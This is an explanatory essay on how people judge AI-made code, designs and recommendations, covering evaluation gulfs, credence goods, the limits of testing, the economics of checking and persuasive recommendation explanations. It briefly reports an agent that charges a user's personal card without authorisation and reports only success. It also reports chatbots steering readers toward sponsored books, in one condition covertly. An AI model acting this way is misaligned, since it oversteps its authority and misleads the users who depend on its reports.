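# How people judge what an AI has made: code, designs and recommendations

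## What it means to judge an AI's output

Judging, or evaluating, an AI's output means deciding whether a particular thing an AI system has made meets the need of the person who asked for it. That thing, called a "work product" here, may be a program, a design, an analysis or a recommendation. The subject belongs to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. It matters more now that AI systems have gone from suggesting the next line of code to acting as coding agents, which plan, write, run and revise code over many steps and deliver whole programs.

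One person asks an AI for an outfit to wear to a summer wedding and gets a picture of a linen suit, a pale shirt and brown shoes. Another asks for a to-do app and gets a page with a text box and an "add" button, plus a few hundred lines of code behind it.

The wedding guest can settle most of the question by looking at the picture, which shows the suit's colours and cut. Nobody knows better than the guest whether they like them. The picture doesn't show how the suit will fit or how the fabric will feel in the heat, but the guest can find out both by trying it on.

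The user can judge the app's visible surface about as quickly, but it shows little of the program. The user cannot tell by looking whether the tasks will still be there after the browser closes, whether a stranger could read them, or what happens when somebody pastes a ten-page document into the text box.

### From making to checking

The standard terms for this problem come from *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985), though later writers often credit them to Norman alone. The paper describes two gaps between a person's goals and the state of a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the commands that the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the machine's output and the person's goals. To cross it, the person has to perceive the output, interpret it and work out whether they have reached their goal.

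In their example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the display gives only the current level. The operator must read it several times and calculate the rate mentally. The display provides the necessary information, but not in the terms of the operator's goal. A second display that shows the rate removes this work. The owner of a to-do app is in much the same position when reading its source code to find out whether tasks survive a restart. The code largely determines the answer, but it is written in terms of function calls and storage keys rather than tasks.

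According to Hutchins and colleagues, practice makes the gulf easier to cross but does not narrow it. A programmer who reads code fluently, for example, is still translating it.

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on AI agents that act for their users, gives a present-day version of the tank example. A travel agent program reports that a flight is confirmed. The user knows that the flight is booked, but not whether it meets the budget or the deadline. A more useful message would include the price, $350, and the fact that the flight lands half an hour later than the user asked.

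AI systems greatly narrow the gulf of execution but do much less for the gulf of evaluation, and may widen it. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, describes the use of these systems as "intent-based outcome specification", in which people state the result they want but not the steps. Nielsen asked an image generator for a magazine cover with a cowboy in a space suit and got four candidates within seconds, a task that would once have taken hundreds of commands in Photoshop. Someone issuing those commands in a well-designed program can check the picture after each one, while someone who describes the outcome sees it all at once. Nielsen disliked the space suits, and observed that a problem can be harder to correct when the user does not know how the system produced the result.

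In *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues named this the production-to-evaluation shift and traced it to much older automation. When cockpits gained systems for detecting nearby aircraft, pilots' work shifted to supervising those systems, and their workload did not fall. Simkute and colleagues add that the shift is relative, since writing a prompt is still a kind of production.

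*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Of six tasks, reviewing code was the only one with an average rating for time spent above "about the same". Among the 88 engineers who answered both surveys, the average for reviewing, testing and debugging exceeded the average for designing, writing and refactoring (restructuring existing code) by 0.26 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and 0.53 in the second. Neither average changed significantly on its own, so the result shows a shift in the balance between the two groups of tasks and does not show a surge in reviewing. The ratings are the engineers' impressions rather than logged hours.

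### Specification, process and evaluation

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, treated checking an AI's output as part of AI alignment, the general problem of getting an AI to produce the outcomes people intend without unwanted side effects. They focused on a small, everyday case in which one person works with one AI system. They divided the exchange into the user's input, the system's processing and the user's assessment of the output, and identified an alignment problem at each step. Their running example is a to-do app.

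Specification alignment concerns what the user wants. If a user asks for a to-do app, the system might reply that it will build a basic one in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. If the user also wanted deadlines, they can say so before the system writes any code.

Process alignment concerns how the system does the work. For example, the system might list the code libraries it plans to use and let the user change them. A good result does not guarantee a good process. In another of Long and Chilton's travel examples, an agent told to book a flight finds that the company's payment account has expired. It charges the user's personal card, which the booking site had on file, and reports only that everything is set. The flight is suitable, but the user never authorised the payment and cannot learn about it from the message.

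Terry and colleagues use "evaluation alignment" to describe whether a user can tell that an output meets their objectives. The first version of their paper called this "evaluation support". Within it, they separate verification, which is confirming that an output does what the user asked, from comprehension, which is understanding how the output works. They call comprehension a much stronger requirement.

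A user could partly verify the app by adding three tasks, deleting one, closing the browser and looking again. Comprehending it would mean knowing where the program keeps the tasks and what it does when that storage is full. Verification, the weaker demand, is often enough, but trying a program out covers only the cases that somebody tried, and reasoning about the others takes some comprehension. Even a short output can be hard to judge. Terry and colleagues mention Move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts could see the whole move, but they took it for a mistake until detailed analysis showed that it was excellent.

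An evaluation aid is anything that comes with an output to help a person judge it. Terry and colleagues suggest four for the generated app:

- comments, which are notes inside the code on what its parts do;
- a summary or explanation of the code in ordinary language;
- an architecture diagram, which draws the main parts of the program and the connections between them;
- a run of the code, with the result on show, in a sandbox (a closed-off environment where a faulty program can do little harm).

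They offer the sandbox run as an example of help with verification and comments as an example of help with comprehension. They say little about another difference between the two. Comments, summaries and diagrams can describe the code wrongly, while a run shows what the code actually did, though only for the inputs that somebody chose.

All four were proposals. Terry and colleagues used their scheme to analyse existing products and research prototypes, but did not test whether any of the aids helps people judge better. The nearest thing to evidence in their paper is a study by Liu and colleagues of a spreadsheet tool that turns a request into code, then turns the code back into plain-language steps that the user can edit. Participants found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code, which is encouraging but does not show that the steps helped them catch more errors.

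Terry and colleagues give image generation as an easy case. People can scan pictures from a generator such as Midjourney quickly, so they have less need for special aids. Terry and colleagues still imagine a display that would link each object in the prompt to its place in the image, so users could check for missing objects. The wedding outfit is nearly as easy to judge, but the guest is judging a picture and will be wearing the actual clothes.

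### Explaining a model and scoring a model

People often confuse judging an output with explaining why a model produced it. Terry and colleagues separate the two. They are concerned with whether the user understands the app, not whether anyone understands the network that wrote it.

In an example from *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026), a designer asks an AI system for a "professional dashboard" and gets a dark theme. The designer can't tell whether the system interpreted "professional" as dark, copied a common pattern or chose the colour arbitrarily. The designer doesn't need to know the reason to decide whether the dashboard is good enough, but knowing it would help them word the next request.

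Explanations can also help people judge an AI's answer directly, but perhaps only by letting them verify it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews studies in which an AI advises a human decision maker, and argues that explanations are useful only so far as they do this. Many do not, which would account for the field's mixed results. The paper also argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If that is right, a clear and even accurate account of a model's reasoning can still leave the user no better able to decide whether to accept the result.

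The other related activity is scoring a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The score describes the model's average performance, but the user of the to-do app wants to know about the one program in front of them.

Even as an average, a score can mislead. SWE-bench Verified gives coding agents real problems from software projects and marks their fixes by running tests. In working projects, a fix normally arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that others review and then accept or reject. The evaluation organisation METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It found that maintainers, the people who look after a project, would have turned down roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after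 feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not read the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. But the result is a reason not to treat a test score as a measure of usefulness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of its material in training.

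### Measuring how well people judge

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, put the user's side of the matter into a formula. They define the verifiability of an agent's work as

V = E[A(s, y\*)]

where s is the person's judgement of an output, y\* is the true judgement, A is a measure of agreement such as accuracy, and E is the average over outputs and tasks. Both judgements refer to what the user meant, not just to the words of the prompt. The definition fits a program better than an outfit, since for matters of taste there may be no y\* apart from the wearer's own opinion.

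A single accuracy figure can rate a user who checks nothing above one who catches most of the faults. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs and 90 of them work. A user who accepts them all without checking is right 90 times, so their accuracy, V, is 0.90. A careful user who catches 8 of the 10 faulty programs but also rejects 10 good ones is right only 88 times, so their V is 0.88.

It therefore helps to count the two kinds of error separately. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a person recognises as faulty. It was zero for the careless user and 80% for the careful one. A false rejection occurs when a person rejects a correct output, and the careful user made ten. Which error does more harm depends on the use. A needless second attempt at a to-do app wastes a few minutes, while a missed security hole in a payment system can be far more serious.

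In its simplest sense, over-reliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) defines it more broadly, as depending on AI outputs more than their accuracy warrants. Someone can over-rely in the first sense without doing so in the second. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a person who doesn't check its answers may be acting sensibly, but will still accept the wrong one. Fok draws a similar distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance.

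Calibration is how closely people's confidence in their judgements matches how often they are right. If the careful user, who got 88 of 100 verdicts right, felt 99% sure of each one, that user was overconfident. Long and Chilton use the word in a related sense, for how well a user's reliance on a system matches what the system can do.

The several kinds of evidence measure different things. Theory can predict which outputs should be hard to judge, but not how often people will fail. Ratings and purchases record what people liked or chose, but buyers can choose badly. In a controlled experiment, the researchers know which outputs are faulty, so they can count the faults participants catch and the sound outputs they reject, but the tasks are usually short and little is at stake for the participants. Project records show real decisions about pull requests, but an accepted change may contain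 an undiscovered fault. Surveys and interviews give people's own accounts of their work, which can be badly wrong. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which AI tools made developers 19% slower, while the developers estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. A survey of those developers would have recorded a gain, though the trial was small and its tasks varied, so the slowdown itself may not generalise.

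## Theory: why some outputs are harder to check than others

### What a buyer can see, try or never learn

Economists studied this problem in consumer products long before AI. In 1970 Phillip Nelson sorted the qualities of a product by when a buyer can learn them, a distinction he restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can judge "search qualities", such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before they buy it. They learn "experience qualities", such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after use.

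Car repair is a standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer whose car runs again after a visit to the garage. The customer can tell that the problem is gone, but not whether the mechanic replaced an engine that only needed adjusting, or charged for a part and never fitted it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists software provision as a prime example, alongside repairs and medical treatment. Similarly, the owner of a to-do app can see that the tasks come back after a restart, but can't tell whether storing them required a database server and three extra libraries.

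Economists use "credence" in two senses. Dulleck and colleagues mean goods whose buyers notice how well they are served but don't know what they needed. Others mean qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a fishing crew caught tuna without harming dolphins. A security hole is a credence problem in the second sense, because the owner knows they want no holes but can't see whether they have one.

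Most products mix all three kinds of quality, so it makes more sense to sort the qualities than the products.

| Work product | Visible at once | Learned in use | Perhaps never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit | Colour, cut | Fit, comfort in the heat | Conditions in the factory |
| Film recommendation | Genre, length, cast | Whether the viewer enjoys it | Whether another film would have pleased more |
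| Web page | Layout, wording | Whether the contact form works | Whether it passes visitors' data to outsiders |
| Data analysis | Charts, stated conclusion | Whether a forecast comes true | Whether the method suited the data |
| Payment system | Checkout screen | Whether ordinary payments go through | Whether an intruder could get in, or already has |

Nearly everything the wearer of the outfit cares about is in the first two columns. The screen is a small part of what the payment system's owner needs, and the most expensive failures are on the right of the table. The data analysis may be the most deceptive of the five, because a chart looks equally finished whether or not somebody dropped the wrong rows.

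How hard a quality is to check can depend on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary, and that a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence problem. A security specialist can likewise inspect what the shop owner must take on trust, though it may take days. Some evaluation aids also help buyers check what they would otherwise have to take on trust, such as the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car.

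Nelson was interested in how far buyers can believe advertisements. A false claim about a search quality gains the seller little, because the customer notices before paying. If the claim is about an experience quality, the customer finds out only after buying, and their main power is not to buy again. Users have the same reason to be cautious about an AI's summary of its own work. A user would immediately notice a false statement about a page's colours, but might not discover one about its encryption for years.

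When buyers cannot judge quality, who bears the loss may matter more than how much information buyers have. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 people play buyers and sellers of a credence good. In theory, the market should have worked well if either sellers had to supply sufficient quality or buyers could see which quality they had received. In the experiment, requiring sufficient quality had a large effect, while letting buyers see the quality had at most a minor one. The sellers were people who could profit by cheating, so the result applies only loosely to AI systems, but it is a reason not to expect too much from information alone.

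### Why testing and reading both run out

Programs are hard to check partly for a mathematical reason. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a new program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. The new program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, the new program would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

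No single method can check whether any given program is correct, because it could also be used to decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. If a last line that prints "done" is added to a program that prints nothing, the new program meets the specification "prints done" exactly when the original stops. It may still be possible to prove a particular program correct, and many everyday programs are far from the difficult cases.

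A more practical limit on testing is time. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Testers therefore try only a sample of the inputs. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time, and 3,000 will miss it about 5% of the time. These figures hold only if the tests resemble later use, so they don't apply to an attacker who is looking for an input that fails.

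*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what spot checks can guarantee when a person questions a language model about a claim. In its example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy J requirements, checking one at random catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J.

With 50 requirements and a single conflict, an organiser who makes 20 such checks will catch the conflict about a third of the time. If the organiser mistakes a sound entry for a conflict in 2% of checks, and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, 20 checks will also lead them to reject a flawless schedule about a third of the time. With more checks, the organiser would catch more real conflicts but also reject more flawless schedules. Zhang and colleagues assume the error rates and tested the scheme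 only with language models in both roles, so how reliably people would carry out the checks is still unknown.

The alternative to sampling is to read everything, which can be too much even for experts. The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Sam Ferguson and Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long text with three large pieces of computer code. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they became exhausted and quit.

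The full proof of the Kepler conjecture appeared nearly eight years after submission. According to *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the journal published it even though the referees could not certify it completely. They had examined many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct in every case, and come to believe in the approach.

Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) defines this as a proof in which every logical inference has been checked, back to the axioms of mathematics. The team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work years and about half a million lines of proof script. One part, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

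The result was trustworthy because people had to take very little of it on trust. HOL Light, the main program used, accepts a theorem only if a small core of code can derive it from three axioms by ten basic rules. The core is a few hundred lines long, short enough for specialists to study closely. At least three groups ran all parts of the verification.

The project settled the conjecture but didn't certify the 1998 proof. The team rewrote the argument and corrected hundreds of small errors, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot assert that the original is free of error.

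People also had to judge whether the computer had proved the right statement. The formal version says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres. A reader has to see that this is Kepler's claim. Dividing by r³ turns the count into a density of at most π/√18, or about 0.74, plus an error of c/r that shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows. Hales says the team took pains to keep the statement simple, which is a form of help for whoever has to judge it. Human judgement had gone from hundreds of pages to a few lines, but those lines still needed a competent reader.

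The same applies to programs. Engineers have produced formal proofs of comparable size for a C compiler and for the core of an operating system. A proof could also establish that a to-do app never loses a saved task, but if the specification leaves out deadlines, the proof cannot show that the user wanted them. The 20 work years are a poor guide to how much work such a proof would take today, because that project had to build many of its tools and revise an unusually difficult argument.

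The effort of reading also depends on how the maker has laid out the work. Ma (2026) makes this point about scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*. A reviewer can often form a first impression of a paper's novelty from the abstract and a figure, but to judge its validity must trace the claims back through the evidence, methods and assumptions. Prose hides many of those links, so every new reader has to reconstruct them. Ma proposes "blueprints", diagrams of claims and their support that an author draws once for all readers, and has built a prototype.

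Ma doubts that better AI alone would solve the problem. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but someone still has to apply a better checker to each one.

### When an answer is easier to check than to find

Some answers take far less computation to check than to produce. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, takes a lot of arithmetic, but Freivalds' test can check a claimed product C without repeating it. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most once in 32. This limit holds even if only one entry in C is wrong, whereas a spot check of a schedule can miss a single error.

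Fok and Weld base their theory of AI explanations on the same gap between finding an answer and checking it. Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze. If it gives no other information, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call evidence like the drawn path, which makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check, a certificate.

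The drawn path can't always show whether the AI's answer is right. If it runs through a wall, the AI's evidence is bad, but there may still be another way out. The path also doesn't help with every question about the maze. Fok and Weld consider an AI that says which of three exits has the shortest route. They predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would help, but that drawing only the route to the chosen exit would be of little use, because the person would still have to find the other two routes.

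The maze illustrates their claim that explanations help only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. A helpful explanation need not describe how the AI reached its answer. In one of their examples, an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, which is enough to verify the answer. In another, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the review to check the answer.

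An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels images correctly 80% of the time when working alone, and has help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise when the AI's answer is correct, and otherwise labels the image themselves, the pair is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

In the published studies that Fok and Weld compare, every clear case of people and AI together doing better than either alone involved explanations that let people check the AI's answer. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the theory still needs direct tests. It also covers only decisions in which an AI recommends an answer, and many of those have no certificate. For example, nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend. The theory is even harder to apply to a generated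 program, which must meet many requirements at once. A test run may be a good certificate for one requirement but worthless for the rest.

### What a check is worth

A small calculation shows when checking pays. Let p be the probability that an output is faulty, L the loss from using a faulty one, c the cost of checking, and d the detection rate. Somebody who doesn't check can expect to lose pL. Somebody who checks pays c every time and still suffers from the faults they miss, for a total of

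c + p(1 − d)L

Checking is worthwhile when c is less than pdL, the expected loss it prevents. This formula assumes that repairing a detected fault takes no time or money.

If p = 0.1, L = 1,000, c = 60 and d = 0.5, the total expected loss is 100 without checking and 60 + 50 = 110 with it, so a sensible user accepts the output unread. An aid that halves the effort of checking lowers the total with checking to 80, which makes checking worthwhile. Another aid, perhaps a short summary, cuts the effort to 10 but also cuts the detection rate to 0.15. The total is then 95, which is better than not checking but worse than checking with the first aid.

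Users tend to overrate the quick aid because they notice the minutes they save more readily than the faults they miss. A user who believes that it still catches half the faults expects a total cost of 60 and will choose it over the better aid.

False rejections add to the loss from checking. If a user rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and each needless replacement causes a loss of R, the added loss averages (1 − p)fR per output. With p = 0.1, f = 0.1 and R = 100, this is 9, which is enough to make the quick aid worse than no check.

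| Option | c | d | Total, p = 0.1 | With false rejections, p = 0.1 | Total, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Unaided check | 60 | 0.5 | 110 | 119 | 70 |
| Aid that halves the cost | 30 | 0.5 | 80 | 89 | 40 |
| Quick aid that misses more | 10 | 0.15 | 95 | 104 | 27 |

The last column leaves out false rejections and shows the effect of a better model. When 2% of outputs are faulty, not checking has the lowest cost of the listed options. The aid that halves the cost is not worth using when the error rate is below 6%.

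Rejections also become less informative. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a user who judges 1,000 outputs at the old error rate rejects 50 faulty outputs and 90 good ones. At the new rate, they reject 10 faulty and 98 good, so about nine in ten rejections are mistaken.

However, people tend to hand bigger jobs to better models, which raises L. If a fault costs 10,000, even at an error rate of 2% not checking costs 200, against 130 with the aid that halves the cost. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) contrasts a faulty prototype, which wastes a few hours, with a false research finding, which can send other scientists in the wrong direction. A user who sensibly stops checking also stops learning what p is.

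### Models of delegation

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add two things to this picture: the worker could do the task without AI, and the person who checks may not be the person who bears the loss. Let a be the AI's chance of doing a task correctly and w the worker's. If the worker delegates, checks, and redoes the task after finding an error, the chance of success is

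a + (1 − a)dw

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the AI alone succeeds 65% of the time and the worker alone 75%. Delegating to the AI without checking is therefore worse than not using it. If the worker detects half of the AI's errors, the success rate rises to 78%, which is better than either alone. In their model, the detection rate increases with effort, quickly at first and then more slowly as the worker runs out of easy errors to find.

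The worker and the employer value success differently. With the same illustrative values and a task that takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, doing it by hand is worth 2.0 to the worker and 6.75 to the employer. Unchecked delegation is worth 3.1 to the worker and 4.9 to the employer. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will therefore delegate the task without checking the output, and the employer is worse off than before the AI was available, even though nobody in the model is lazy or deceived. A worker who is good at spotting errors finds it worthwhile to check, and both gain.

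In the model, the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore switch a worker suddenly from one to the other. Huang and colleagues find that, because of this switch, a better AI can reduce the value of some workers' output.

These conclusions assume a worker who knows the relevant probabilities and makes the best possible choice on each task separately. The basic model also assumes no false rejections. Huang and colleagues report that the main pattern holds when they allow for mistaken beliefs about the AI and for tasks of varying difficulty. This makes the result less fragile, but it still describes a hypothetical worker.

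In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Where both are low, firms can automate safely. Where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable, they expect a "Runaway Risk Zone", in which firms have reason to use unchecked work because they keep the gains while others share the losses. Tasks that are hard to automate stay with people, whether or not anyone can verify the results.

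They predict that the gap will widen, because computing keeps getting cheaper while checking takes human time. They add that automation may weaken people's ability to check, since people become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. Huang and colleagues' model can't represent this loss of skill, because it assumes a single task and fixed abilities.

As evidence, Catalini and colleagues note that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. The pattern fits, but these were also among the first things AI did well, so we can't tell how much ease of checking mattered. The forecast also depends on how much tools can reduce the effort of checking. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, but warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

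These models take detection rates as inputs, and they don't show whether people weigh costs this way at all. Using averages can also reverse the answer about whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose half of all faults are visible and cause a loss of 400 each, and the other half are hidden and cause a loss of 1,600 each. The average loss is still 1,000, and a user who catches every visible fault and no hidden one still has a detection rate of one half. At an error rate of 10% and a checking cost of 30, the formula gives a total of 80, but the true figure is 30 + 0.05 × 1,600 = 110, which is worse than the 100 expected without checking.

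## Ratings, purchases and votes: judging clothes, images and designs

### What a picture of an outfit leaves out

Clothes are a good test of how much people can judge by looking, because online shoppers routinely choose them from pictures. A photograph shows the style and whether the pieces match, but not the fit. In a survey of fashion recommender systems (programs that suggest clothes to shoppers), Deldjoo, Nazary and colleagues (2022) name fit as the main reason for returns to online retailers. Sizing systems differ around the world and manufacturers interpret them differently, so shoppers can't fully rely on knowing their usual size.

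Some retailers get round this by posting customers a box of clothes chosen for them. Customers try the clothes on at home and send back whatever they don't like, but Deldjoo and colleagues consider the approach hard to scale.

Returns also show that clicks and purchases are weak evidence of good judgement. Researchers who train recommender systems often assume that a user likes any item they have clicked on, bought or reviewed, so a dress that somebody bought, tried on and sent back counts as liked. A click shows that the picture was attractive, and a purchase shows that the buyer expected to like the dress. A return is better evidence of what the buyer thought of the dress itself, though some people keep clothes they dislike because sending them back is a nuisance.

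Virtual try-on, which puts a garment onto a picture of the shopper, is meant to supply the missing information on the screen. *SiCo* (2024) tested a version that lets shoppers change the garment's size. Participants used two versions of a shopping website and reported that the size control gave them a clearer idea of how clothes would look on them and more confidence in their selections. The added confidence is an improvement only if it is justified, and checking that would require comparing what participants expected with how the real garments fitted.

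The evidence for AI outfit assistants is more limited. In *FashionM3* (2025), 12 people spent an hour with an assistant that suggests outfits, discusses them and shows them on the user. Eleven found it helpful for everyday outfit decisions. With so few people, the true share of users who would find it helpful could be as low as about 62%. Their answers also don't show whether the assistant helped them dress better.

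### Explanations that sell and explanations that inform

An AI's recommendation often comes with a sentence or two about why the item suits the user. In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) distinguished between "promotion", which is getting the user to accept the item, and "satisfaction", which is helping the user predict whether they will like it. In their experiment, people rated a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, then rated it again after reading about the book itself. A good explanation would make the two ratings agree. One kind of explanation, which showed how readers with similar tastes had rated the book, led people to overrate it. In an earlier experiment by Herlocker and colleagues, a similar chart had been the most persuasive of 21 displays for recommending films.

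Reading about a book is not the same as reading it, so Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, used music, because people can listen to a few songs in minutes. They showed 237 people artists they didn't know, each with a line such as the number of Facebook users who liked the artist or the name of a friend who did. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check out each artist. The average rating was 2.71 when the line named a close friend and gave the number of others who liked the artist, and 2.08 when it named a friend picked at random.

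At least three days later, 175 of the participants listened to some of the artists without seeing the explanations. The type of explanation no longer made a significant difference. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.17, so the first accounted for about 3% of the variation in the second. The correlation may be low partly because the questions differed, since a person can expect to like an artist without planning to look them up. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made people's guesses worse. But it does show that people's willingness to try something may be a poor predictor of whether they will enjoy it.

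Many studies of explanations measure only the first of these. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model increased people's intention to consume the recommended item, which is promotion in Bilgic and Mooney's sense. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared explanations that gave only a film's good points with others that also gave its drawbacks. People rated the one-sided explanations higher for trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction. Yet a drawback is often the most important thing for a person to know. A guest choosing a linen suit for a long summer wedding should probably be told that linen creases, even if that makes the recommendation less pleasant to read.

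People may also give high ratings to explanations that are false. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had a language model explain film recommendations from prompts with different amounts of information. In one prompt, they asked for an explanation that would make the system transparent to a layperson, but gave no information about the user's tastes or how the system worked. The model made up the missing details.

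When 216 people rated explanations from five of the prompts, these invented ones had the highest average, 3.63 out of 5. The lowest, 3.12, went to short explanations based on the link that the recommender had used. People didn't mark down the invented explanations, but this doesn't mean that they preferred fiction, because they tended to rate longer texts higher and the top four averages were close. They were also less likely to spot a false claim than a real user would be, because the recommendations were for other people. Even so, of the six statements they rated, they agreed most strongly that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations.

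People's ratings can also improve without their choices changing. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from options that matched their stated preferences. Plain information about sustainability improved people's opinion of the explanations but left their choices essentially unchanged. When the text framed the information more persuasively, 69% chose a sustainable option, and when it mentioned what other people chose, 67% did. All three versions gave the same environmental facts, so the extra sustainable choices came from the presentation.

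Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested persuasion by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep, using either a search page or an AI chatbot. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

| How the sponsored books appeared | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
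| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbot nearly tripled the sponsored books' share. Because those books were selected at random, the increase can't be explained by their being better or suiting people better. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any steering, and a seller looking at the sales figures would have seen a great success.

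The participants did not seem to feel cheated, though. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as the others. Perhaps many of the books would have suited them equally well, or perhaps they couldn't yet judge the book because they hadn't read it. People who used any of the chatbots were happier with the experience than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book was a good fit.

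For clothes, the corresponding experiment would ask people what they expect from an outfit, with and without the text, and then what they think of it after wearing it. In *Explainable Outfit Recommendation with Joint Outfit Matching and Comment Generation*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2018) built a system that pairs tops with bottoms and writes a comment on why they match. They evaluated the comments by measuring their overlap with ones people had written on a fashion website. They suggest that explanations help users make faster and better decisions, but their measurements show only that the comments resemble human ones.

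Evidence from other products suggests that a few flattering words beside an outfit are more likely to make customers accept it than to help them choose well. Text might help more if it described what the picture doesn't show, such as the weight of the fabric or whether the jacket runs small. Customers could check those details when the parcel arrives.

### How votes become rankings

People who rate the same thing often disagree. Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the five groups of human raters. Some of this disagreement comes from the scale, because one person may give a 4 where another with the same opinion gives a 3.

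Side-by-side voting removes that part of the problem. The voter sees two outputs for the same request, usually without knowing which system made which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. To turn many such votes into a ranking, analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a score s and assumes that the chance of a voter preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

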